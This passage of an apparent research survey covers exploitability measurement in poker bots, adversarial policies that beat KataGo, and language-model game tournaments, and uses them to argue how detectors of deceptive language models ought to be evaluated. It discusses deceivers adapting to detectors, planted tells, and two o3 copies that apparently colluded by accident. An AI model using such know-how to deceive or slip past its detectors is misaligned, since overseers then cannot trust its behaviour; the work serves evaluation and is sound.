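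The researchers also used Cepheus as a nearly optimal opponent for older programs. They had it play two million hands against each of the programs below. A match of 100,000 hands would have had a margin of error of 31, which is more than any of these programs lost to Cepheus.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 27 | 298 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 23 | 267 |
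| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 11 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9 | 37 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessors, but it was the most exploitable of them all. Its designers had solved the game in separate parts, which let them include more detail but removed any guarantee about the worst case. The last two programs lost about the same amount to Cepheus, although one was nearly three times as exploitable as the other.

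As in the bluffing game, a nearly optimal opponent can earn about the same from players with very different bluffing habits. Cepheus doesn't change its play when an opponent bluffs too often. But it profits from plain errors, such as folding a hand worth playing, and this may be why it won 87 from even the best fifth of the regular players on its website.

### Local best response, step by step

No-limit hold'em, the more popular game, has over 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in limit hold'em. That is far too many for an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called *local best response*. It plays ordinary hands against the program under test. It can't see the program's cards, but it can find out how likely the program would be to take any action with any given hand.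 On each turn it does the following:

1. **Track the hidden hand.** At the start, every pair of cards that the method doesn't hold itself is equally likely. After each action by the program, the method multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would act that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.
2. **Estimate the chance of winning.** The method runs through every way the remaining public cards could fall and works out how often it would win if nobody bet again.
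3. **Look one action ahead.** It gives folding a value of zero and computes the average gain from calling and from each bet size on a fixed list.
4. **Act.** It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if nothing is worth more than zero.

Let P be the chips in the pot, c the cost of calling and w the chance of winning. A call is then worth

wP − (1 − w)c

For a raise of r chips, let f be the chance that the program folds at once and w′ the chance of winning if it doesn't. The raise is worth

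fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + r) − (1 − w′)(c + r)]

In an invented example, the pot holds 100 chips in the last round of a hand. The method has a middling hand and has calculated that the program is equally likely to hold a better or worse one. The program then bets 100, which it always does with its better hands and does as a bluff with 60% of its worse ones. Multiplying each probability of 0.5 by these betting rates gives 0.5 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.625 for a better hand and 0.375 for a worse one. Calling is worth 0.375 × 200 − 0.625 × 100, or 12.5 chips. If the program would fold all its bluffs to a raise of 200 and call with its better hands, that raise would be worth −112.5 chips, so the method calls.

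If the program had bluffed with 50% of its worse hands, a call would have had an expected value of zero, and at 40% the method would have folded. The method responds to these differences immediately because it takes the bluffing rate from the program's strategy, while a human opponent would have to estimate the rate from past hands.

Local best response is a legal way of playing poker, and the true best response is by definition the most profitable one. So local best response can't win more on average than the true best response, and its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. (Luck can still inflate the winnings in a finite sample, so Lisý and Bowling give confidence intervals.) In symbols, with u standing for average winnings against the program,

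u(local best response) ≤ u(best response) = exploitability

The bound from local best response can be much too low. Lisý and Bowling showed this with a player who always calls and has a stack of 200 big blinds. The best reply, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand, is to wait for all the public cards and then bet everything if one is more likely to win than lose. Local best response earned only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was slightly ahead. It earned 49 when the researchers made it wait for the last two rounds, and nothing when they let it only call or fold. The target was the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the limits on the exploiter.

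### What it found

In the 2016 competition, the top three no-limit programs finished within 24 of one another. Lisý and Bowling could test Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third, but not the winner. They also tested the University of Alberta's entries from 2013 and 2014. The table gives the winnings of local best response against three of these four programs.

| What local best response could do | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
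|---|---|---|---|
| Only call or fold | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |

After allowing for chance, Lisý and Bowling estimated that each of the four programs had an exploitability above 3,180. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much to its worst opponent if it had folded every hand.

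Most of this weakness came from grouping similar hands together. Unfamiliar bets mattered less, and against the 2014 Hyperborean the method could win just as much using only bets that the program had trained on.

Slumbot had narrowly beaten Act1 in the competition, yet Lisý and Bowling found Act1 to be the least exploitable of the four. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) later put the gap in exploitability between the two at 1,300, although their matches had ended within 20. This ranking is not certain, because each figure is only a lower bound and Act1's true exploitability could be higher than Slumbot's. The order reverses when the method can choose from all the bet sizes in every round. It is much more certain that both programs had enormous weaknesses that the competition had not revealed.

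Ordinary opponents seem to have exploited very little of this weakness. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tested four new programs against a later version of Slumbot. The most successful won 111, and one built from hand-written rules won 57. Slumbot may have improved since 2016, but if its worst-case loss was still near 4,000, the best of the four won about 3% of what was available.

### When the exploiter loses

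Lisý and Bowling also tested a program called Full Cards, which distinguished every hand but had trained with only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. When local best response was limited to the same four actions, it lost 536. They could compute a full best response for this restricted game, and it won 90, so the program was exploitable even though local best response lost heavily to it.

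Full Cards showed a much larger weakness when local best response could use other bet sizes. It treated an unfamiliar bet as one of the bets it was built to handle, and local best response won 2,403. With only four extra bet sizes, local best response still won 1,849.

The program DeepStack avoids this kind of rounding. Before each action, it solves the part of the game just ahead from the actual cards and bets, rather than looking up a stored strategy for a simplified game. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of later play. In late 2016, 33 professional players lost to it by an average of 492 over about 45,000 hands. Moravčík and colleagues also ran local best response against it in four settings, and the method lost by between 383 and 775 in each. One setting focused on the second round of betting, where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks.

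Moravčík and colleagues say this shows only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search, not that it has none. That seems right. When local best response could only call or fold, it lost 424 to Full Cards and 428 to DeepStack, so that test could not distinguish a program that could be beaten for at least 2,403 from one with no known weakness. The tests with many bet sizes are better evidence for DeepStack because they exposed Full Cards, but they show only that DeepStack lacks the weaknesses this method is good at finding.

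When an exploiter beats a poker program, its winnings show the minimum size of the program's weakness. A loss, however large, doesn't show how the program would do against its worst-case opponent. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports that an exploiter called local best response lost 1,623 to a new program trained by self-play, which was about level with a recent version of Slumbot over 900,000 hands. Local best response lost more to the new program than to DeepStack, but this doesn't show that the new program is harder to exploit, because the exploiter may have played worse against it.

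Li and colleagues come close to a related mistake. After local best response lost 336 to one of their programs, they said the result did not prove the program flawless, but they also took it to show that the program aims for low exploitability. A failed attack can be some evidence of strength if the attacker usually succeeds against comparable targets. But the known successes of local best response were mostly against programs built on simplified games, while Li and colleagues' program was a neural network trained by playing against earlier versions of itself.

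Researchers now tend to choose the measurement by the size of the game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses because brittle strategies can score well against fixed opponents. *NashPG* (2025) also reports exact figures for small games, but for large ones it uses both head-to-head matches and opponents trained against a frozen copy of the program.

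### How much of this is deception

Exploitability covers a program's whole strategy, so a program can lose heavily without bluffing badly. For example, it may lose on bets that are not bluffs because it overestimates the strength of its hand. The figure of 3,180 therefore does not measure bluffing skill.

The tests in which local best response could only call or fold come closer. An exploiter that never bets cannot win by bluffing or applying pressure. When the program bets, the exploiter can only decide whether to believe the bet, which makes it a detector in almost the same sense as player 2 in the bluffing game. Knowing each program's betting habits, this detector won between 407 and 1,048 from the four competition programs and lost more than 400 to DeepStack. Some of its winnings probably still came from the programs' honest misjudgements, but it could not use most of the other ways of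 exploiting a program.

Programs that bluff about equally well in matches can therefore differ greatly against an opponent that knows when each of them bluffs. Likewise, two language models that deceive an ordinary detector equally often may have very different success rates against a detector fitted to each one. The poker results give no reason to expect models to rank in the same order against both kinds of detector.

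We can't tell from the poker results how large the difference would be for language models, because the poker exploiters had an unusually large adaptation budget. Local best response could look up exactly what the program would do with each of the 1,326 possible hands. A company testing its own model can run it many times in honest and deceptive roles and estimate how often it says particular things in each role, but it can't list everything the model might be hiding or every sentence it might use to hide it. The company's detector will be an approximate best response at most, so the drop in the deceiver's success is a lower bound on the drop a perfect detector could achieve at the same false-positive rate.

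The evaluator can at least check whether the exploiter is any good. Lisý and Bowling found that their method was too greedy by testing it on a player whose exploitability they could work out by hand. For language models, the evaluator could test the adaptive detector on a deceiver with a deliberately planted tell. If the detector can't find that tell, its failure to find one in another model is very weak evidence that none exists.

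## Opponents trained to beat one strong player: Go, chess and Liar's Poker

Local best response uses a poker rule of thumb, valuing each action as though nobody will bet again. Most other games have no obvious equivalent, so researchers train the exploiter instead of writing it by hand. A new agent repeatedly plays against a frozen copy of the player under test. Because the copy doesn't change, the agent can treat it as part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon, and use ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. A perfect learner would find the exact best response, but real learners fall short, so their winnings are again a lower bound on exploitability.

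### Search guided by a learned network

Timbers and colleagues built a general exploiter of this kind, modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and chess. Before each move it runs many simulations of how the game might continue:

1. It fills in whatever it can't see, such as the target's cards. It works out how likely each possibility is in the same way as local best response, and draws one at random.
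2. It plays forward from there. On its own turns it favours moves that did well in earlier simulations or that it has seldom tried. On the target's turns it consults the frozen strategy.
3. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, a neural network estimates the position's value, and the search credits that estimate to the moves that led there.
4. After a set number of simulations, it picks a move according to how often the search tried each one.

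The network then learns from the finished games to predict the results and the moves the search selected, which improves the next search.

The first two steps require access to the target's strategy. If the exploiter can see only the target's moves, it can estimate their probabilities by querying the target repeatedly, or train an imitation of the target. A poor imitation weakens the exploiter, but its winnings are still a lower bound on the target's exploitability because it earns them against the real target.

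Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on seven small games for which they could compute exact exploitability. The games were variants of Goofspiel, a bidding game, and Scotland Yard, a pursuit game, and the targets roughly approximated an equilibrium. The exploiter recovered between 95% and 99.9% of the exact value. It did less well in full-size poker, where against a player that always raises it got 89% of the maximum in limit hold'em and 77% in no-limit. The second figure is probably too low because the researchers could compare the result only with an upper limit on the maximum. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips to play games and four more to train the network.

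Despite all this computation, the learned exploiter did not always win more than local best response, the poker-specific method. Against a player that chooses at random between calling and raising, the learned exploiter won 47.9 big blinds per hand and local best response won 24.4. But against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, the learned exploiter won only 1.259 big blinds per hand. Local best response had won 4.020 from the original when it was made to wait for the last two betting rounds. An evaluator with only the learned exploiter would have badly underestimated Slumbot's weakness.

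Since each figure is a lower bound, the evaluator can run several exploiters and keep the highest figure. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on systems with thousands of agents, does this with three exploiters built by different methods. An exploiter's settings matter as well as its method. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained 432 attackers that differed only in their settings and tried all of them on six defended agents. The most damaging 5% of settings for one defence overlapped little with those for the others. An exploiter whose settings were tuned on one target may therefore be a poor test of another, even when the evaluator retrains it against the new target.

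### Why one excellent opponent won't do

Using one very strong opponent against every player would take less computation than training a new exploiter for each, but such an opponent can leave much of a player's weakness unexploited. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, Timbers and colleagues report that a near-equilibrium player of Leduc poker, the simplified game mentioned earlier, won only about 30% of what could be won from a weak agent.

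If y is the weak player's strategy, and u and V are the average payoff and game value as before, the most that an opponent using strategy x can gain from y's mistakes is

max over x of u(x, y) − V

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) notes that an equilibrium player may forgo some or all of this sum. In the bluffing game, the equilibrium detector forgoes all of it, because it does equally well against all three deceivers. The Leduc player's 30% presumably came from errors that lose chips to any competent opponent.

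The 30% figure comes from one small game, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. But it shows a useful way to report results, as a share of what a best response would win. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports its poker results this way to compare performance against opponents that differ widely in how weak they are. It has to leave out a near-equilibrium opponent because even a best response would win only about 0.001 big blinds per hand, and random variation would be much larger than any share of that amount.

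### Two Go agents and a chess agent

Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style agents to play the board game Go. The agents differed in how their networks learned to evaluate positions, and one beat the other in 77% of their games. However, the trained exploiter won about 40% of its games against the stronger agent and only about 20% against the weaker one, so the researchers concluded that the stronger agent was more exploitable.

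These figures don't establish that. A best response does at least as well as any other opponent, and the stronger agent beats the weaker one 77% of the time. In the worst case, the weaker agent therefore loses at least 77% of its games, regardless of the exploiter's result. Likewise, a copy of the stronger agent would win half its games against the original if they took turns to move first, which is better than the exploiter's 40%. The exploiters had evidently not learned enough to measure either agent's worst case. The comparison suggests only that the same amount of training produced a more successful exploiter against the stronger agent.

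The researchers then changed the training schedule so that the exploiter first faced an agent allowed one simulation per move, then 10, and so on up to the full 800. They report that this raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, put the same result at 90% against the agent without search and 65% against the agent with 800 simulations. By either account, the exploiter now beat the same unchanged agent it had been losing to.

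The preprint reports no exploit against the later chess checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved late in training. Chess agents may be harder to exploit, but this result is weak evidence of robustness because the exploiter in Go also seemed to fail until the researchers found a better schedule.

### KataGo and its adversaries

The most informative experiments concern KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code and networks. They ran for several rounds, with KataGo and its adversary adapting in turn. Go has no hidden information, so players can't bluff as they do in poker, but the adversary's exploits work by leading KataGo to misjudge the position. The adversary thus resembles a deceiver that has adapted to a detector, with KataGo as the detector that fails to notice the trap. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the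 game, often until one move before the decisive capture.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They started each adversary from a random network and trained it only on games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weaker ones. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the 2022 network playing without search. It exploited the rules by luring KataGo into passing when ending the game meant losing it. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. With this rule, KataGo played about as well as before, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

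They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it used a quite different strategy. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. This *cyclic* adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against the unpatched 2022 network at 4,096 visits, where KataGo examines about 4,096 possible continuations before each move. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

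The adversary can beat KataGo but is otherwise a terrible Go player. It loses to amateurs who have no chance against KataGo. Because the results are non-transitive, a tournament rating for the adversary would not usefully predict how well it does against KataGo.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic trap was already under way. By May 2023 the defence seemed to have worked. Playing without any search, the retrained network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. When KataGo had just 32 visits, the adversary won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against the retrained networks, and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued the work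 with later versions of both KataGo and the adversary.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Cyclic adversary | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | Original | 97% |
| May 2023 | 32 | Original | 0% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained again | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Same as above | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Another retrained version | 56% |

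The 27% in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the later work. The developer had added positions from the latest attacks to the training before the May 2024 network appeared.

The 47% in the third row shows that KataGo was still vulnerable, which the second row alone would not have revealed. The second row was a fair test in that the adversary had beaten a superhuman version of KataGo almost every time, but by then it was a fixed opponent that KataGo had trained to resist. The third row gives the kind of result that was missing from the table of invented deception scores.

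The rule against early passing ended the passing trick, but training on examples of the cyclic trap left KataGo vulnerable to variants of it. The variants look much alike to a human player, and a novice can learn to avoid them all. Tseng and colleagues also found an exploit that was not a variant of the cyclic trap. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

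### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since KataGo's developer cared mainly about ordinary playing strength, Tseng and colleagues also tried a more determined defence. For nine rounds, they alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final network beat all eight earlier adversaries in nearly every game, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

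A new adversary, which had never played against the intermediate networks, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore had some effect, since deeper search by the 2022 network had done little to stop the original cyclic adversary. How large the effect appears depends heavily on the number of visits.

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did relatively badly against the version of KataGo it was trained to beat, so those versions could have seemed robust. But the ninth adversary later beat all of them, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. Without the later rounds, an evaluator could not have told whether an adversary was stuck or its target was robust.

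Tseng and colleagues then tried replacing KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a transformer, the type used in language models. They estimated that the new program played at top human level with enough search, but it lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer, commenting on the *Beyond the Board* summary, said that this exploit and the one that won 81% were both still cyclic attacks. Self-play is one remaining possible cause, since a program trained only against its own style of play may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

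### Humans against KataGo

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. Wang and colleagues report that this player beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat anyone.

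In ordinary play, KataGo gives the handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The series is a good measure of the gap between the two in normal games, but it is almost no evidence of KataGo's worst-case performance.

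The cyclic weakness may well persist. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that humans can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing in a confused, seemingly incompetent way, even at a nine-stone handicap (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His claim was a remark rather than a test result, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

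### Liar's Poker and the third player

Unlike Go and chess, Liar's Poker involves hidden information and open bluffing. In the reduced version that *Beyond Reasoning* studies, each player gets three digits between 1 and 3. Players take turns challenging the last bid or making a higher one. A bid of "four 2s" claims that all the hands together contain at least four 2s. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder may raise it once more or let it stand. The bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the final bid is true and pays one to each if it is false. Every player is both a deceiver and a detector, because players can bluff when they bid and challenge bids they doubt.

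Solly, the program tested, learned by playing against itself. In two-player games it roughly held its own against former Wall Street traders with decades of experience, losing 4 units per 100 hands with a standard error of 10. A small network trained for a million steps against a frozen Solly won 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. The human matches were too short to reveal a weakness of this size, and the humans had not practiced against Solly for a million steps as the network had.

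In the three-player game, the researchers trained an exploiter against two frozen copies of Solly. Against a Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round, half of what a player would earn by winning every round with a successful bid. Against later versions, this fell to about 0.25. Quadrupling the size of the exploiter's hidden layers did not improve results, which suggests that the network was not too small. But every exploiter trained for the same one million steps, so the decline could mean that Solly's flaws became smaller, harder to find, or both.

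The 0.25 measures how much one player can gain by deviating against two copies of Solly, which lose an average of 0.125 each. This differs from exploitability in two-player games. Even a score of zero, which would mean an equilibrium, would give Solly no guarantee, because with three players both opponents can change strategy at once. *Mean-Field Diffuser* also tests one deviating agent against copies of the agent being evaluated, so its "estimated exploitability" has the same limitation.

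An exploiter in a single seat can't measure what opponents could do together, and two opponents can reduce Solly's winnings without planning to. Solly won 9 units per 100 hands in two-player games against OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. In a preliminary three-player test against two copies of o3, it lost 3 units per 100 hands, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. The researchers suspect that the copies colluded by accident. Both bid predictably from their hands and took each other's bids at face value, so each copy could learn a good deal from the other's bids.

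### How much training the exploiter needed

Timbers and colleagues want evaluators to report the exploiter's training alongside exploitability, and their experiment in Leduc poker shows why. One target player always folded and had an exploitability of 1. The other, produced by stopping a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm after seven iterations, had an exploitability of 1.01. The scores are nearly the same, but the exploiter's learning curves show that the second player was harder to exploit.

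The KataGo studies report how much computation it took to beat a much stronger target. The passing adversary needed about 20 days on one graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The cyclic adversary needed about 2,223 days, or 14%. Both beat the 2022 network virtually every time when it played without search, so their win rates alone don't show that one took about a hundred times as much computation as the other. (The cyclic adversary also learned to beat versions that search, which accounts for part of the difference.) Retraining the cyclic adversary against the May 2023 networks took another 1,155 days and raised its win rate against them to only 47%. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that training KataGo much more against such attacks could eventually make exploiting it require too much computation.

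The training computation used to find an exploit is an upper bound on the amount needed, since somebody may find the same exploit with less. The exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on the damage. The upper bound can drop suddenly once an exploit is public: the expert who learned the cyclic attack from game records needed no training computation. Likewise, the computation measured in training a detector against a deceptive model would apply to the first detector to find the model's tell, and later detectors could simply look for it.

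The computation used to train different adversaries can be compared fairly only at the same level of success. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the computation used to train its target. The original adversary used 14%, but this difference does not show that nine rounds of defence made KataGo easier to exploit, because the newer adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original had won 97%. The starting point also matters, because a retrained adversary starts with whatever its predecessor learned.

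In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Once an attack exists, training KataGo to resist it takes relatively little computation, so the computation needed to find new attacks limited how many KataGo could learn from.

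## Tournaments and ratings among language models

Training an exploiter takes thousands or millions of games against one model, which gets expensive when a company charges for every move. A tournament costs much less because each game gives information about every model in it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso spent about $2,000 on the 2,054 games behind their Among Us ratings of 18 models. But a tournament compares models only against the opponents entered in it.

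### How the pool sets a rating

Suppose deceivers A and B each face detectors X and Y, which have the same false-positive rate. A fools X 90% of the time but Y only 20% of the time. B fools X 60% of the time and Y 50% of the time.

| Success rate (invented figures) | Deceiver A | Deceiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Against X | 90% | 60% |
| Against Y | 20% | 50% |
| Average over X and Y | 55% | 55% |
| Average with a second copy of X | 67% | 57% |
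| Average with a second copy of Y | 43% | 53% |
| Worst case in any of these pools | 20% | 50% |

Deceivers A and B both average 55%. Adding a second copy of detector X puts A ahead by ten points, and adding a second copy of detector Y instead puts B ahead by ten, although the deceivers and the kinds of detector are unchanged. The worst-case scores stay at 20% and 50%. Near-copies are common in practice because companies tend to offer several related models at once.

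Elo ratings have the same problem because each player gets a single number, which can't rank A above B against one detector and below B against another. If every deceiver meets every detector equally often, A and B get the same fitted rating because they succeed equally often overall. The ratings then predict that each will fool X 75% of the time and Y 35% of the time, which is wrong for both.

In real results, the ranking of two models sometimes changes with the opponent. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play limit hold'em against several fixed programs. Over 100 games against a program called NFSP, OpenAI's o4-mini lost 105 chips, while Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, won 8. Against another program, DQN, o4-mini won 111 chips and Llama3-8B lost 177.5. But luck typically moves a 100-game total by about 100 chips,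 so the change in ranking may not be real.

### Ratings that ignore copies

In 2018 David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy that treats evaluation as a game. One imaginary player picks a deceiver, another picks a detector, and the payoff is the deceiver's success rate. The evaluator finds an equilibrium of this game and scores every deceiver against the equilibrium's mix of detectors.

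In the table above, the equilibrium is B against Y. The player choosing deceivers can't do better than B against Y, and the player choosing detectors can't do better than Y against B. Each deceiver's rating is therefore its success rate against Y, which is 20% for A and 50% for B. Adding copies doesn't change the ratings, because choosing either of two identical versions of Y, or a mix of them, gives the same results as choosing Y.

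But the equilibrium still depends on which distinct detectors are in the pool. Suppose someone enters a detector Z that is sensitive to one of B's habits, so that B fools it only 10% of the time, while A fools it 40% of the time. The player choosing detectors now picks Y and Z half the time each, and both deceivers average 30% against that mix. B has lost its lead even though it hasn't changed. Its earlier 50% was high partly because the pool didn't include Z.

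A deceiver's lowest success rate against any detector in a pool approximates its success rate against the detector best able to catch it, although the search for that detector consists only of waiting for new entrants. A better detector could only lower this rate. But sampling error can make the lowest rate look too low. If ten detectors each judge 50 statements from a deceiver whose true success rate is 50% against all of them, the lowest of the ten results will average about 39%. An evaluator who wants to report the worst case should retest the detector that produced it on fresh statements.

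### Kaggle Game Arena

The largest recent tournament is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the tournament's results for models available in February 2026. Companies have since released stronger models, so the rankings are now mainly useful as evidence about the method.

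In the poker tournament, ten models played two-player no-limit hold'em. Each of the 45 pairings lasted 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice and swapped the players' cards the second time. Within a sequence, each model could read the full history of earlier hands, including its opponent's cards, so it had some chance to adapt.

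GPT-5.2 finished first, winning 466 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and had a winning record against all nine opponents. Grok 4 finished third with 271 but had a winning record against only three. It made most of its profit from a few opponents, and beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 949, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. Yet it beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 65% of their matches.

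Their betting habits suggest an explanation. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it was first to act. Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded to 44% of such raises, more than any other model, while Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time. A player who raises with almost any hand will do well against an opponent who folds that often and badly against one who often re-raises. Similarly, the constant bluffer's results in the bluffing game depended on how often the detector called.

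A single weak entrant also changes the other scores. One player's winnings are another's losses, so the ten scores add up to zero. The other nine models averaged a profit of 105, but without GPT-5 mini they would have averaged zero. Grok 4 probably benefited from GPT-5 mini's presence more than most.

### Rating Werewolf players role by role

Werewolf requires a different calculation because players win as teams and the roles are unequal. Each game in the Arena has two werewolves, four villagers, a seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. The organisers first tried the usual rules with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight seats, and the villagers' side won 73% of the games. The seer could announce itself at once and rely on the doctor's protection every night. The organisers then adjusted the rules until the figure fell to 57%. A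 werewolf's raw win rate therefore depends on the rules as well as on its own skill and its opponents'.

For the ratings, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a method that Siqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025. It has three imaginary players. Two of them each choose a model, a and b, and the third chooses a role r. If v(a, r) is the share of games that model a wins in role r, the payoffs are

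- to the player who chose a: v(a, r) − v(b, r)
- to the player who chose b: v(b, r) − v(a, r)
- to the player who chose the role: |v(a, r) − v(b, r)|

The third player scores highest by choosing roles that separate the two models, so a role in which everyone does about equally well gets little weight. The researchers then solve for a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal suggests a choice to each player and no player gains by ignoring it. There are usually many such equilibria, and the researchers use the one that spreads its weight most widely, so that a rating does not depend on a single badly measured role. They also give less weight to roles where the win rates are uncertain. A model's rating is its average lead in win rate across the rivals and roles that come up in the equilibrium.

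Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the eight models tested after 31,472 games, at +0.10 percentage points. GPT-5 mini was last at −6.78 and did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weak specifically as the seer, which a single overall win rate would have hidden. The researchers interpret this weakness as difficulty in sharing private information without arousing suspicion.

The method chooses the most revealing roles but not the most difficult detectors. A model's win rate as a werewolf is already an average over all the villagers it faced, so the calculation would treat A and B in the table above as equally good deceivers. Extra games against gullible villagers could still raise one werewolf's rating above another's.

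Switching to Elo did not change the ranking in this tournament, and the head-to-head results contained no non-transitive cycles. However, random samples of only 1,000 games contained about two cycles per sample, so a small tournament can look non-transitive by chance. The check for cycles also combined each model's results across all roles, so it could not have detected a werewolf that fools one model's villagers but not another's.

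### One near-equilibrium opponent

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests every model against the same poker program rather than a pool of opponents. The program plays an approximate equilibrium strategy and had earlier beaten the poker bot Slumbot over 150,000 hands. Each language model played it for 5,000 hands with no memory of earlier hands, and the researchers used a statistical correction for luck that cuts the number of hands needed by about 90%.

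Every model lost to the fixed opponent. GPT-5.3 lost the least, 160 at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-4, from 2023, lost 1,362. An advantage of using a fixed opponent is that a score from March 2026 will still mean the same thing when new models arrive, unlike a tournament rating.

Three models appeared both in this test and in the two Game Arena tournaments:

| Model | Game Arena poker | GTO Wizard benchmark | Game Arena Werewolf |
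|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | won 271 | lost 600 | 7th of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | won 176 | lost 223 | 4th of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | lost 152 | lost 301 | 1st of 8 |

A different model ranks first in each column. In the middle column, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error, but Grok 4 trails Claude by about two standard errors and lost nearly as much as a player who folds at every opportunity. The two poker tests also differ in that the GTO Wizard matches used deeper stacks and gave the models no history to learn from. Still, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the success of Grok 4's constant re-raising mainly to weaker opponents, and the GTO Wizard program was not a weak opponent.

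Provost and colleagues say that their benchmark does not measure exploitability. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. One is an action that loses money even against a perfect opponent. The other is a reasonable action taken too often or too rarely, such as bluffing with every losing card, which loses nothing until the opponent adjusts. Their program doesn't adjust, so, like the equilibrium detector in the bluffing game, it punishes only the first kind.

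The researchers suspect that the second kind of mistake is serious. When the program opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its very best hands, so a re-raise was almost never a bluff. In this situation GPT-5.3 resembles the deceiver who never bluffs, and the best score in the benchmark does not measure how much an opponent who noticed this could gain.

### Impostors that win without deceiving

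The tournaments so far score models by results. Mirakhor instead tried to measure deception directly in Among Us, using a benchmark called AmongUs-X, which covers 21 models and 8,718 games. Before anyone speaks in a meeting, each player's model states how likely it thinks each other player is to be an impostor. It does so again just before the vote. An impostor's *deceptive efficacy* is

ΔS = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

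If crewmates on average give an impostor a 30% chance of guilt before the meeting and 41% afterwards, its deceptive efficacy is −0.11.

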